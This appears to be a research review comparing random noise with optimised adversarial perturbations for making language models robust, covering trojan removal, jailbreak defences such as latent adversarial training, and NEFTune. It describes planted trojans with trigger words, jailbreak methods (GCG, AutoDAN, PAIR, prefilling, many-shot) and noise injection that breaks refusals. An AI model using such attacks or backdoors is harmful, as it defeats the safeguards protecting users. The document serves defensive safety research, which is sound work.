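The text classification experiment used DeBERTa-v3-large, trained to flag passages in which somebody gets hurt. The trojans were eight mislabelled sentences, each copied 250 times into the training data. One, about a robot doctor healing a patient, was labelled "injurious". For LAT, Casper and colleagues perturbed the third of 24 hidden layers. For adversarial training, they perturbed the embeddings, since a gradient step cannot turn one word into another. The test attacks were passages that people had written to fool a classifier, so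 none of the three methods had trained the model on anything like them.

This time LAT did best in the middle of the frontier, at the checkpoints that balanced ordinary and adversarial performance most evenly, but elsewhere it did not always beat adversarial training or RLP. LAT improved the area under the frontier by 1.1% more than adversarial training did for the human-written attacks, and by 1.0% more for the trojans. Casper and colleagues plot the RLP results but do not give a corresponding number.

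These margins are small enough that how the settings were chosen matters. A frontier keeps only the best checkpoints from many runs, which makes every method look better and gives an advantage to whichever had the most attempts. Casper and colleagues also chose the layer for LAT by sweeping over layers for good clean and robust performance. An appendix describes the DeBERTa sweep as the same experiment with the layer varied. If it used the same test passages, LAT's layer was partly fitted to the test data. They acknowledge that LAT is sensitive to the choice of layer and needs more tuning than adversarial training. A careful developer might therefore see a smaller advantage over random noise than the best checkpoints suggest.

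### Text generation and trojans that grew stronger

For text generation, Casper and colleagues used the chat model Llama-2-7b-chat. They first trained it on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, so that it had undesirable behaviour to forget. They also planted eight trojans, poisoning 25 of the desirable examples for each. Each trojan paired a trigger word from the radio alphabet with a nonsense sentence as the response. For example, "charlie" triggered a line about a stolen figurine that would hide for an unknown grapefruit. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable examples, perturbing the fourth of its 32 hidden layers for LAT.

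Casper and colleagues scored the model by its loss on held-out text. A higher loss on undesirable text means the model is less likely to produce it, while a higher loss on desirable text means the model has become worse at its intended task. They ran every experiment on two public datasets.

On the first dataset, Anthropic's collection of preferred and rejected chat answers, all the results for undesirable text lay roughly on one line, because each method changed the loss on rejected and preferred answers together. Casper and colleagues conclude that the two sets of answers were very similar. Such a dataset cannot distinguish the methods, so the tie there between random and optimised noise is not evidence either way. On the second, BeaverTails, which labels answers as harmful or harmless, LAT beat adversarial training throughout.

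LAT removed the trojans better than adversarial training after fine-tuning on the Anthropic data but worse after fine-tuning on BeaverTails, even though the trojans were identical. Summarising all their experiments, Casper and colleagues say that LAT in the best layer usually beats both RLP and adversarial training. But their language model experiments covered two tasks, with small margins in one and this reversal between datasets in the other.

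With certain settings and stopping times, a trojan became stronger during clean fine-tuning. The loss on the planted sentences fell, so the model became more likely to produce them. This happened under RLP as well as under LAT and adversarial training. Training with random noise can therefore leave a model with a stronger trojan, but the noise may not be the cause. All three methods also fine-tuned on clean text, and Casper and colleagues do not list a run with clean text and no perturbation, so the fine-tuning alone could explain the effect.

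Without a plain fine-tuning run to compare with RLP, the experiment does not show what random noise adds, except perhaps through runs with very small noise. Comparing LAT with RLP shows only what optimising the perturbation adds, and all three methods tested use perturbations. Casper and colleagues also did not test jailbreaks, and a higher loss on harmful text written by someone else does not show that the model would refuse a request for it.

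### Why dropout interferes with the search

Dropout and adversarial training can get in each other's way. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, fine-tuned pretrained language models with adversarial perturbations to the word embeddings. Their method takes $K$ ascent steps, moving the perturbation a fixed distance along the gradient $h$ each time:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\!\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{h(\delta_t)}{\lVert h(\delta_t)\rVert}\right),$$

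where $\Pi_\epsilon$ scales the result back to length $\epsilon$ if necessary. Standard PGD training uses only the final perturbation to update the weights. FreeLB averages the weight gradients from all $K$ points on the way, which cost almost nothing extra because the same backward pass produces them.

Dropout interferes with the gradient ascent used to find the perturbation. Each pass through the network normally draws a new dropout mask $m$, the list of units to switch off, and each mask defines a different network with effective weights $\theta(m)$. Successive steps from $\delta_t$ to $\delta_{t+1}$ therefore increase the loss of different networks, and the resulting perturbation is not the worst case for any of them. Zhu and colleagues fix this by drawing one mask per batch of examples and holding it for all $K$ steps. Each perturbation is then optimised against a single network, while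 the weights still train under many masks across batches.

They tested the fix with RoBERTa-large, a model in the BERT family, on three tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language understanding tests. The scores are medians over five random seeds, with $K=3$.

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | FreeLB, new mask each step | FreeLB, same mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (RTE) | 85.61 | 87.14 | 88.13 |
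| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 67.57 | 69.31 | 71.12 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 90.69 | 90.93 | 91.42 |

Changing the dropout mask lost between about two-fifths and two-thirds of the improvement. The one-point difference on RTE could be chance, since the standard deviation across seeds was at least 1.2 points, but the results went in the same direction on all three tasks. This matters when comparing dropout with adversarial training, because if the adversarial runs keep ordinary dropout on, their perturbations are weaker than they look and random noise will seem more competitive than it is.

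FreeLB also trains on some random noise. Its search starts from a uniform random perturbation, and the first of the $K$ weight gradients comes from that starting point. With three steps, one of the three gradients therefore comes from an unoptimised perturbation of length about $0.58\,\epsilon$. Zhu and colleagues compared FreeLB with ordinary fine-tuning and other kinds of adversarial training, but their main results do not include training on random starting points alone, so they do not show how much of the gain depends on the search.

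Zhu and colleagues measured robustness only in the embedding space and did not attack the models with actual text. On examples that every model classified correctly, they ran a 2,000-step search for the largest rise in loss near each input. On RTE, the median rise was $5.1\times10^{-4}$ after ordinary fine-tuning and $3.0\times10^{-4}$ after FreeLB. On CoLA, FreeLB lowered it from $6.1\times10^{-4}$ to $1.4\times10^{-4}$, whereas standard PGD training raised it to $128.2\times10^{-4}$. They say that they were interested in generalisation and set the security benefits aside.

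### When random noise did as well

If generalisation is the goal, random noise may be enough. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, replaced the adversarial search with noise from a normal or uniform distribution. Their method, R3F, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022), which used R3F as a baseline, writes the penalty as a divergence in both directions between the model's output on clean embeddings and its output on noisy ones:

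$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(x+z)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x+z)\,\Vert\,p(x)\big).$$

Here $p(x)$ is the list of probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers, $z$ is Gaussian noise, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two lists are identical. The penalty trains the model to keep its output stable when noise is added, and it does not use the correct label.

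Aghajanyan and colleagues report that R3F and a close variant did better than two adversarial methods, FreeLB and SMART, with less computation. They cite results in classifying sentences, writing summaries and transferring to new languages. They attribute the improvement to the penalty, which they say slows the damage that ordinary fine-tuning does to the general-purpose representations a model learned in pretraining.

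A little algebra suggests why random noise can compete on classification. For small $z$, the penalty is approximately $z^\top F z$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which records how quickly the output probabilities change in each direction. Random noise of length $e$ in $n$ dimensions gives an average penalty of

$$\frac{e^2}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}(F),$$

while the worst perturbation of that length gives $e^2\lambda_{\max}(F)$, with $\lambda_{\max}$ the largest eigenvalue. With two classes there is only one way for the probabilities to change, since one rises exactly as the other falls. $F$ then has a single nonzero eigenvalue, and the trace equals $\lambda_{\max}$. The random and adversarial penalties become the same function apart from the factor $n$, and a larger weight on the penalty can make up for that factor.

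The equality breaks down as the number of possible answers grows. With $K$ classes, $F$ can have $K-1$ nonzero eigenvalues, and a chat model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Training can then lower the trace by flattening many harmless directions while leaving one steep direction almost unchanged, and an attacker needs only that one. The algebra also assumes small perturbations, but jailbreaks can be large. This argument is an inference from the formula, and the R3F results do not test it.

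Those results therefore don't show whether robustness improved, since a model can generalise better without improving in the worst case, as is possible under Wager's formula for dropout. The same caution applies to NEFTune, a later method that adds random noise to embeddings during instruction tuning.

### What optimised perturbations did against jailbreaks

Adversarial training for chat models can use a more specific search. Instead of raising the loss in general, it looks for the perturbation that makes a particular harmful answer most likely. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, applied this to the embeddings. For a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat y$, they find a perturbation $\delta$ that makes $\hat y$ likely and then minimise

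$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u).$$

The first term teaches the model to refuse under the perturbation, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third is ordinary training on harmless conversations $x_u$ with good answers $y_u$, which stops the model from refusing everything. This method is called CAT. A variant called CAPO drops the harmless conversations and instead limits how far the model's preference for the refusal can move from the original model's.

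The perturbations were small, between 5% and 10% of the average length of a token's embedding. Ten search steps needed 20 passes through the network, compared with about 2,570 for a search over actual tokens. The test attacks, however, did use text. GCG uses gradients to find a string of tokens to append to the request. AutoDAN evolves fluent jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the request over and over. These are the attack success rates in percent:

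| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (2B), original | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| Gemma (2B), CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Gemma (2B), CAPO | 17.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5 | 65 | 90 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 20 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, original | 42.5 | 0 | 10 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 |

These effects are far larger than any in the dropout experiments on text classifiers, and they carried over from perturbed embeddings to real prompts. They were measured on 40 harmful requests, so each successful attack changes the success rate by 2.5 percentage points, and a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Some of the gain also came from refusing too much. Mistral-7B trained with CAPO answered only 64% of harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones, down from 100%. CAT left Mistral-7B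 nearly as vulnerable to PAIR as before.

Xhonneux and colleagues included the control that Casper's comparison lacked. They fine-tuned Gemma with CAPO but without any perturbation, and its robustness did not improve. In another test, a single search step gave about as much robustness as ten. The perturbation therefore matters, but one gradient seems to be enough to find a useful one. That weakens the case for random noise, whose main attraction is that it avoids the computation needed for the search.

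They also found that models with a higher loss under embedding attacks had a higher loss under GCG, with a correlation of 0.99. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is what a standard test gives for that correlation with four models, so this is weak evidence that embedding attacks can substitute for real ones.

### Separating the perturbation from the refusal training

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, moved the targeted search into the hidden layers. They perturbed four layers spread through the network, touching only the positions that hold the user's prompt, and added this to embedding perturbations like those in CAT. Their control was refusal training on similar pairs of harmful answers and refusals, without perturbations. The attack success rates for Llama-3-8B, in percent, are averages over three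 training runs:

| Attack | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Prefilling puts the opening words of a compliant answer into the model's reply. AutoPrompt is another gradient-guided token search. A many-shot attack fills a long prompt with examples of the model complying.

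Across the six attacks, refusal training alone (the middle column) reduced the average success rate from 19.6% to 6.0%, and adding the perturbations reduced it to 1.8%. Refusal training therefore produced about three-quarters of the total fall. Without the middle column, a reader could wrongly credit the whole fall to the perturbations. In Xhonneux's experiment, training without perturbations had no such benefit, so the size of the control effect in one model and recipe cannot be assumed to hold for another.

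Adversarial perturbations still stopped most of the attacks that succeeded after refusal training. They reduced the success rate of PAIR, which refusal training had raised somewhat, from 14.3% to 3.3%, with a standard error of about 1 point on each figure. This training took nine times as much computing as refusal training alone. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their automatic judge sometimes counts failed attacks as successes, in some cases perhaps more than half of those it reports, so the true rates may be lower. They also jailbroke the trained Llama-3 model by hand, so the automated attacks did not find all of its weaknesses.

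Sheshadri and colleagues' main comparison does not include random noise. Their closest test compared targeted LAT with untargeted LAT, which searches for any perturbation that raises the loss. Untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT under some attacks and much worse under others, so an optimised perturbation can fall short because it produces the wrong kind of failure. Random noise has no target at all, so it would presumably do worse still.

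### Later tests of latent training

Two groups re-tested the method in 2026. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) compares targeted LAT with its own defence, which adjusts selected features inside the model while it answers. The comparison covered four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and 12 jailbreak methods. LAT made all four models safer, and on three of them it reached a higher peak level of safety than the paper's own defence. On Llama-3.1-8B the two were about equally safe, but LAT reduced the model's general usefulness markedly more. LAT also used about twice as much training data, so the comparison is inexact. The results still show that LAT improved safety when tested by a team other than the one that proposed it.

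Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that LAT trains on too narrow a range of failures. Pushing a model towards one fixed harmful answer mostly makes it comply directly, whereas real jailbreaks also use role play, code and other languages. Their method learns a set of directions $v_1,\dots,v_K$ together. It adds each direction to an early layer and records $c_k$, the average shift that $v_k$ causes in a deeper layer over a batch of harmful prompts. The search then maximises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix $C$ whose columns are these shifts. Since

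$$\lVert C\rVert_* \le \sum_k \lVert c_k\rVert_2 ,$$

with equality only when the shifts are at right angles to one another, the search rewards directions that have large effects and different ones.

Their results are scores from a judge that rates how harmful each answer is, with lower scores being safer. The averages over the seven attacks are calculated from the scores for each attack. CodeChameleon, one of these attacks, disguises the request in code. The last column gives the percentage of harmless but borderline requests that the model refused.

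| Model and training | Average harm score | CodeChameleon | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 29.4 | 23.3 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, targeted LAT | 10.2 | 19.9 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Chen's method | 4.1 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 15.7 | 22.3 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, targeted LAT | 6.6 | 19.2 | 38.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, Chen's method | 4.2 | 8.3 | 19.5 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 50.8 | 25.9 | 1.2 |
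| Mistral-7B, targeted LAT | 12.7 | 22.8 | 4.7 |
| Mistral-7B, Chen's method | 5.3 | 8.9 | 4.2 |

Targeted LAT again reduced harmful answers overall, but it barely helped against code. It also nearly quadrupled refusals of harmless requests on all three models, so some of its apparent robustness comes from refusing more requests in general.

An observation by Chen and colleagues suggests that training on random noise may help little, even though the noise is diverse. Their directions started out random, and at that stage they rarely caused a jailbreak. Most answers still began with a refusal. The directions produced harmful answers of recognisably different kinds only after optimisation. A model that already refuses under random perturbations has little to correct when it trains on them.

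Randomly placed perturbations did work when their direction was meaningful. Deep-Refusal, another method in the same comparison, uses a direction that researchers had already identified as associated with refusing, and removes it from the model's activations at randomly chosen layers and token positions. Its average harm scores were 9.0 on Qwen, 6.7 on Llama and 11.9 on Mistral, about the same as targeted LAT's.

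Chen and colleagues also ran an ablation on Qwen2.5-7B. Training on the same refusals without perturbations reached the lowest training loss and left the model the most vulnerable. Targeted LAT came next, and training on 64 directions protected the model as well as training on all 512. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the diversity of the 64, which they selected to be as different from one another as possible. Confirming this would require a comparison with 64 similar directions, because the many-direction runs differ from targeted LAT in the number of directions, their diversity, and how the search finds them.

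None of these jailbreak studies includes, in its main comparisons, a model trained on random vectors of the same length as the optimised ones. Such a model would be easy to add. In Xhonneux's recipe, for instance, a random draw could replace the search while the refusals, harmless conversations and number of updates stay the same. A second version could increase the noise until the model's ordinary performance falls as far as it does under the optimised perturbations. This would guard against concluding that random noise fails when it was merely too small.

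## Noisy embeddings in instruction tuning

Instruction tuning turns a pretrained language model into an assistant by training it on instructions and good answers to them. NEFTune, a widely known method, adds random noise to the embeddings during this stage to improve the model's answers. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, reported large gains on a benchmark scored by another language model, but they did not rigorously test whether the noise changed what the model refuses. A limited search, which included papers from 2025 and 2026, found no later study that did. The evidence on robustness is therefore indirect and mixed.

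### How much noise NEFTune adds

For a text of $L$ tokens with $d$ numbers in each embedding, NEFTune draws $Ld$ independent random numbers $u_{ij}$ between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. It scales them all by the same factor and adds them to the embeddings:

$$x'_{ij}=x_{ij}+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}}\,u_{ij}.$$

The model makes its predictions from the noisy embeddings, and training updates the weights as usual. Training adds new noise at every step, and developers switch the noise off when the model goes into use.

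The setting $\alpha$ fixes the length of the whole noise vector $\delta$. The square of a number drawn evenly from −1 to 1 averages 1/3, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2=\frac{\alpha^2}{Ld}\cdot Ld\cdot\frac{1}{3}=\frac{\alpha^2}{3},$$

and the length is about $\alpha/\sqrt3$. That is 2.9 at $\alpha=5$ and 8.7 at $\alpha=15$, however long the text is. Longer texts therefore get less noise per token. At $\alpha=5$, each token's share has a length of about 0.29 in a text of 100 tokens and 0.14 in a text of 400. The scaling rule comes from FreeLB and related adversarial training, but NEFTune's noise points in a random direction.

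Each coordinate of the noise has variance $\alpha^2/(3Ld)$. Putting this into the earlier formula for small noise gives an average penalty of

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{6}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H)}{Ld},$$

which is $\alpha^2/6$ times the average curvature of the loss over all $Ld$ directions. As with the R3F penalty, a single sharply curved direction barely affects that average. By the square-root rule, noise of length 2.9 in the earlier 100-token example typically changes the loss about as much as a perfectly aimed perturbation of length 0.0045.

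Jain and colleagues also checked whether the noise could turn one token into another. They added it to 5,200 examples and looked up the real token nearest to each noisy embedding. No token changed at any $\alpha$ up to 15, the highest value they used in training, but some changed from 25 upwards. NEFTune therefore does not train the model on substituted words, so any protection it gives against typed attacks must come from some general change to the model.

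### Results on chat benchmarks

Most of the experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters, and the main measure was AlpacaEval. In this test, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with answers from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons that the tested model wins. These are the results for LLaMA-2-7B after fine-tuning on four datasets, with the average length of its answers in characters:

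| Fine-tuning data | Win rate, no noise | Win rate, NEFTune | Length, no noise | Length, NEFTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 29.79 | 64.69 | 375 | 1,062 |
| Evol-Instruct | 70.34 | 79.60 | 864 | 1,403 |
| ShareGPT | 68.74 | 76.28 | 1,011 | 1,497 |
| OpenPlatypus | 62.00 | 70.61 | 1,101 | 1,694 |

The gain on Alpaca made the method famous, but the size of that gain depends heavily on the judge. When ChatGPT judged the same two models, the win rate rose from 48.26% to 62.55%, a gain of 14 points instead of 35. Jain and colleagues also trained at three noise levels and reported the one ChatGPT scored highest on AlpacaEval. On Alpaca this choice made little difference, since the three levels' scores differed by at most 1.4 points.

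NEFTune also improved a model that already had extensive chat training. LLaMA-2-Chat won 71.37% of comparisons as released, 74.44% after further fine-tuning on Evol-Instruct, and 81.74% when that fine-tuning included noise. Scores on four multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness were about the same with and without noise.

The gains were smaller with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights to four bits. With ChatGPT as judge, LLaMA-2-7B trained on Alpaca scored 26.71% without noise, then 31.43%, 28.57% and 29.01% as $\alpha$ rose from 5 to 10 to 15. For the 13-billion-parameter model on Evol-Instruct, the win rate rose from 56.96% without noise to 61.30% at $\alpha=10$, then fell to 57.39% at $\alpha=15$. More noise did not reliably improve results, even for the purpose NEFTune was designed for. Only one of the five combinations of model and data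 improved each time the noise increased.

On LLaMA-1-7B, NEFTune's random noise did better than FreeLB's adversarial noise. With ChatGPT again as judge, the win rates were 62.30% for ordinary fine-tuning, 63.48% for FreeLB and 67.45% for NEFTune. Like the R3F results, these are evidence about generalisation, not resistance to attack.

### The overfitting account

Jain and colleagues think that NEFTune works by reducing overfitting. Ordinary fine-tuning, in their view, fits a model too closely to the formatting, wording and text length of a small dataset. They suggest that the noise reduces this effect and lets the model draw more on what it learned in pretraining.

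"NEFTune: Noisy Embeddings Improve Instruction Finetuning" compares two LLaMA-2-7B models fine-tuned on Alpaca, one with noise added to its embeddings during training and one without. Measured without noise, the NEFTune model had a clearly higher loss on its training data than the ordinary model, and a slightly lower loss on Evol-Instruct, which neither had trained on. On prompts from the training set, the NEFTune model's answers shared fewer words and phrases with the answers in the data than the ordinary model's did.

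The choice of benchmark also fits this account. The answers in Alpaca came from text-davinci-003, which is also the opponent in AlpacaEval. A model that imitated its training data perfectly would therefore win only about half the time, and could do better only by departing from that data. However, Evol-Instruct answers are about five times as long as Alpaca answers, so the lower test loss may partly reflect a greater tendency to write long answers. Jain and colleagues acknowledge they have no conclusive explanation of why the method works.

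### Do longer answers explain the gains?

Both human and machine judges tend to favour longer answers, and NEFTune lengthened answers on all four datasets. The gains in win rate even follow the same order as the proportional increases in length, with Alpaca first and ShareGPT last. Jain and colleagues responded by making an ordinary model write more. These are GPT-4's judgements of LLaMA-1-7B after fine-tuning on Alpaca:

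| Method | Win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.36 | 375 |
| Same model, prevented from stopping before 250 tokens | 38.58 | 1,111 |
| Same model, asked for a long and comprehensive response | 48.01 | 621 |
| NEFTune | 61.99 | 1,058 |

"NEFTune: Noisy Embeddings Improve Instruction Finetuning" concludes that length alone cannot explain the gain. That seems right, but the table suggests that length could explain much of it. Asking the model for a fuller answer closed more than half the gap, even though those answers were still about 40% shorter than NEFTune's. Preventing the model from stopping matched the length, but a model forced past its natural ending may only add padding. Neither test compares answers that are equally long and equally natural.

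In a small human study, the researchers themselves compared answers from the NEFTune model and the ordinary model. They preferred NEFTune's answer in 88 of 140 cases and called 22 a draw, a win rate of 74.6% excluding draws. With GPT-4 as the judge, NEFTune's win rate over the ordinary model was 92.8%, which overstated the human preference.

In a later experiment, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) came closer to holding length constant. For *Long Is More for Alignment*, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 of the longest answers in Alpaca, after ChatGPT's underlying model had rewritten them. The resulting models already wrote long answers, so NEFTune could add little length. The win rates below are from AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers with those of a much stronger model, so they are lower overall. MT-Bench is a separate test in which GPT-4 scores answers from 1 to 10.

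| Starting model | Win rate, without → with NEFTune | Average length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.00 → 7.88 | 1,732 → 1,801 | 4.18 → 4.28 |
| Mistral-7B | 11.74 → 11.94 | 1,170 → 1,199 | 6.00 → 6.18 |
| Llama-2-13B | 8.44 → 8.76 | 1,646 → 1,582 | 6.09 → 5.98 |

For Llama-2-7B, some benefit remained at nearly equal length. *TACOS* (2025), which proposes a method for selecting instruction data, found a similar rise for that model, from 8.12% to 9.64%. The gain almost disappeared for the other two models in the table. With 805 questions, even the 1.88-point rise is only about 1.5 times its standard error, assuming each question is a win or a loss and the two runs are independent.

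These are raw win rates. AlpacaEval later introduced a length-controlled version, which *RainbowPO* (2024) describes. That version fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers, then sets that difference to zero and recalculates the win rate. The correction would probably change Zhao and colleagues' comparison very little, because the lengths are already close, but it could greatly reduce the original 35-point gain.

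An independent comparison also found a modest effect. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Alpaca and had GPT-4 grade the answers. NEFTune scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning on all seven types of task, averaging 2.23 against 2.08. But when GPT-4 graded separate qualities, NEFTune was slightly behind on helpfulness, clarity, depth and engagement, and ahead only on factuality. Plain LoRA raised the average much more, to 2.95 on the same tasks.

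### The missing test of refusals

Jain and colleagues say in their ethics statement that they did not rigorously evaluate toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests. They also warn that the LLaMA-2-Chat model they trained further may have lost some of its ability to avoid toxic output. Zhao and colleagues also did not address safety. The survey of noise methods in *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) describes NEFTune as an aid to following instructions and lists as defences other techniques, which add noise at inference.

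The LLaMA-2-Chat experiment would be a good starting point for testing how noise affects a model's response to jailbreaks. Jain and colleagues trained one version on Evol-Instruct with noise and another without, using the same random seed for each run, so the same set of jailbreaks could be run on both. The released chat model would be the wrong control because it has not had the further training, which can itself affect safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning of a Mistral model on Dolly, a general-purpose instruction dataset, raised both the average and the maximum toxicity of the answers that were not refusals.

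The same study shows why one answer per prompt is not enough. In response to one harmful request, the same fine-tuned model refused and criticised the user in one sample but produced racist and xenophobic comments in another.

A test should also score how harmful the answers are, separately from how often the model refuses. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) compared defences that perturb a model's embeddings, its weights or both during safety training, though not with NEFTune's random noise. All the defended models refused every harmful prompt until the researchers fine-tuned them on poisoned data. Afterwards, the model trained with only weight perturbations still refused 50% of harmful prompts and the one trained with both refused 20%, but the latter had the safest content according to OpenAI's moderation score. The distinction matters for NEFTune because a model that writes longer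 answers could give more harmful detail without refusing less often.

### Why less overfitting could help or hurt refusals

Jailbreaks often keep a harmful request and change the format, wording or length of the text around it. According to the overfitting account, NEFTune makes a model less dependent on these features. If the fine-tuning data include refusals, the noise might therefore help the model learn to refuse a kind of request, not just the particular sentences it saw.

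NEFTune might also help when the data contain no refusals but the starting model already refuses, because a model that fits new data less closely could keep more of its old behaviour. *Guardrails in Logit Space* (2026) offers some indirect support. It constrains a model's scores for safety-related tokens during fine-tuning, and constraining randomly chosen tokens also improved safety. The researchers suggest that the constraint preserves information from the original model, but are unsure of the mechanism. NEFTune has no such constraint. Its higher training loss shows that the model fits the new data less closely, but the weights could still have moved far from where they started.

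Even explicit constraints work poorly when they treat every token alike. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on data meant to remove its refusals. A weak constraint on all tokens did not stop the loss of safety. A strong one did, but the model then failed to learn the new task. Constraining mainly the first few tokens of the answer, where the model's refusals largely begin, preserved safety and still let the model learn the task. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) found lower attack success rates on every dataset when it constrained only safety-related tokens instead of all tokens. NEFTune spreads its noise evenly over a text, so it seems an inefficient way to protect refusals.

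The overfitting account also suggests how NEFTune could make a model less safe. A base model has learned to continue text from the web and has had no safety training. If it learns to refuse only from the fine-tuning data, noise that returns it to its pretrained behaviour could make it more likely to comply with harmful requests. Refusals would be especially vulnerable if they depend on a few opening tokens, because a slightly weaker fit there could change the whole answer.

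NEFTune's effect on refusals may depend on the starting model. It could help a chat model keep refusals it already has, but hinder a base model that is learning to refuse. Testing only LLaMA-2-Chat would miss the second possibility. A fuller experiment would also fine-tune a base model on a mixture of ordinary answers and refusals, with and without noise, and measure how often each version refuses harmful requests in familiar and unfamiliar wording.

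## Safety training with noise inside the model

Jain and colleagues added noise while a model learned to follow instructions. Other researchers have used noise in safety fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but they mostly tested threats other than jailbreak prompts. Training with noise in the activations preserved refusals under similar noise, but only at strengths close to those used in training. Another method trains the model's activations to resemble noise. It made a chat model much harder to retrain for harmful purposes, as long as the attacker's data resembled the defender's, but it did not make the model safer against adversarial prompts.

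### Random noise can break refusals

Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added fresh Gaussian noise to the activations of every layer while open chat models with 2 to 27 billion parameters answered harmful requests. They classified the answers with Llama Guard 2, Meta's safety classifier. In most of the models, the noise raised the share of unsafe answers, by up to 27%. This presumably means percentage points, since Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers only about 1% of the time without noise.

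Shahani and Scheutz searched, model by model, for noise strong enough to change the results and weak enough to leave the text readable. Most models had such a range, so as noise increases, refusals fail before the ability to write coherent sentences does. This is compatible with the earlier calculation, in which random noise was a very weak attack, because they did not show that noise is an efficient one. Anyone able to alter a model's activations could also steer them in a chosen direction, which should take a much smaller disturbance.

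Llama Guard 2 may also mistake garbled text for harmful text. Shahani and Scheutz say they limited the noise and checked answers by hand to reduce this problem.

Qwen2.5-7B was the exception, going from coherent refusals straight to gibberish or no output as the noise increased, with no harmful stage in between. Shahani and Scheutz suspect that reinforcement learning explains the difference, because Qwen's developers rewarded harmless answers during that stage of training. However, Qwen2.5 also had a revised architecture and more pretraining data than Qwen2 (18 trillion tokens, compared with 7 trillion), so comparing the two cannot isolate the cause. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. The 7-billion-parameter Gemma model was less resistant than the 2-billion one, while the newer Gemma-2 with 27 billion parameters was much more resistant.

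Resistance to noise is also a poor guide to resistance to jailbreaks. In Chen and colleagues' jailbreak tests, the original Qwen2.5-7B scored nearly twice as high for harm as the original Llama-3-8B. Yet noise weakened Llama's refusals and not Qwen's. Two models are too few to establish a general rule.

### Safety fine-tuning under noise

In the first version of their paper, Shahani and Scheutz also concluded that deeper safety fine-tuning gives no extra protection from noise. They based this on an arithmetic experiment, in which they fine-tuned Gemma 2B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and varied the number of passes through the data and the number of different problems in it. Under strong noise, all the fine-tuned models scored about the same. Refusals may behave the same way, but the experiment did not measure them. In a revised version, they report that deeper safety tuning adds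 only marginal protection.

The revision also tests adding noise during safety fine-tuning as a remedy. This helped the model keep refusing under noise, but the protection was largely confined to the noise strengths used in training.

The geometry of random noise offers a possible explanation. If each of $n$ coordinates receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$, the noise vector has a length of about $s\sqrt{n}$, and that length varies between draws by a proportion of only about

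$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2n}} .$$

With 4,096 numbers in an activation vector, the length of the noise vector varies by about 1%. Training at one noise strength therefore covers only a thin shell of points around each clean activation, and training at several strengths covers several such shells. This does not ensure that the model behaves well between or beyond them. This explanation is an inference from the geometry, and Shahani and Scheutz's results do not test it.

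They suggest building safety into a model's reasoning instead, because they found that step-by-step reasoning largely survived the noise. They tested a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, on 15 competition maths problems. It solved 4 without noise, an average of 3.2 to 4.2 at the three weakest noise levels, and 0.8 to 1.8 at the three strongest. The outline of a solution often survived even when the arithmetic was wrong. But this model gave unsafe answers to 71% of harmful requests before any noise was added, so the test cannot show whether reasoning would protect refusals from noise.

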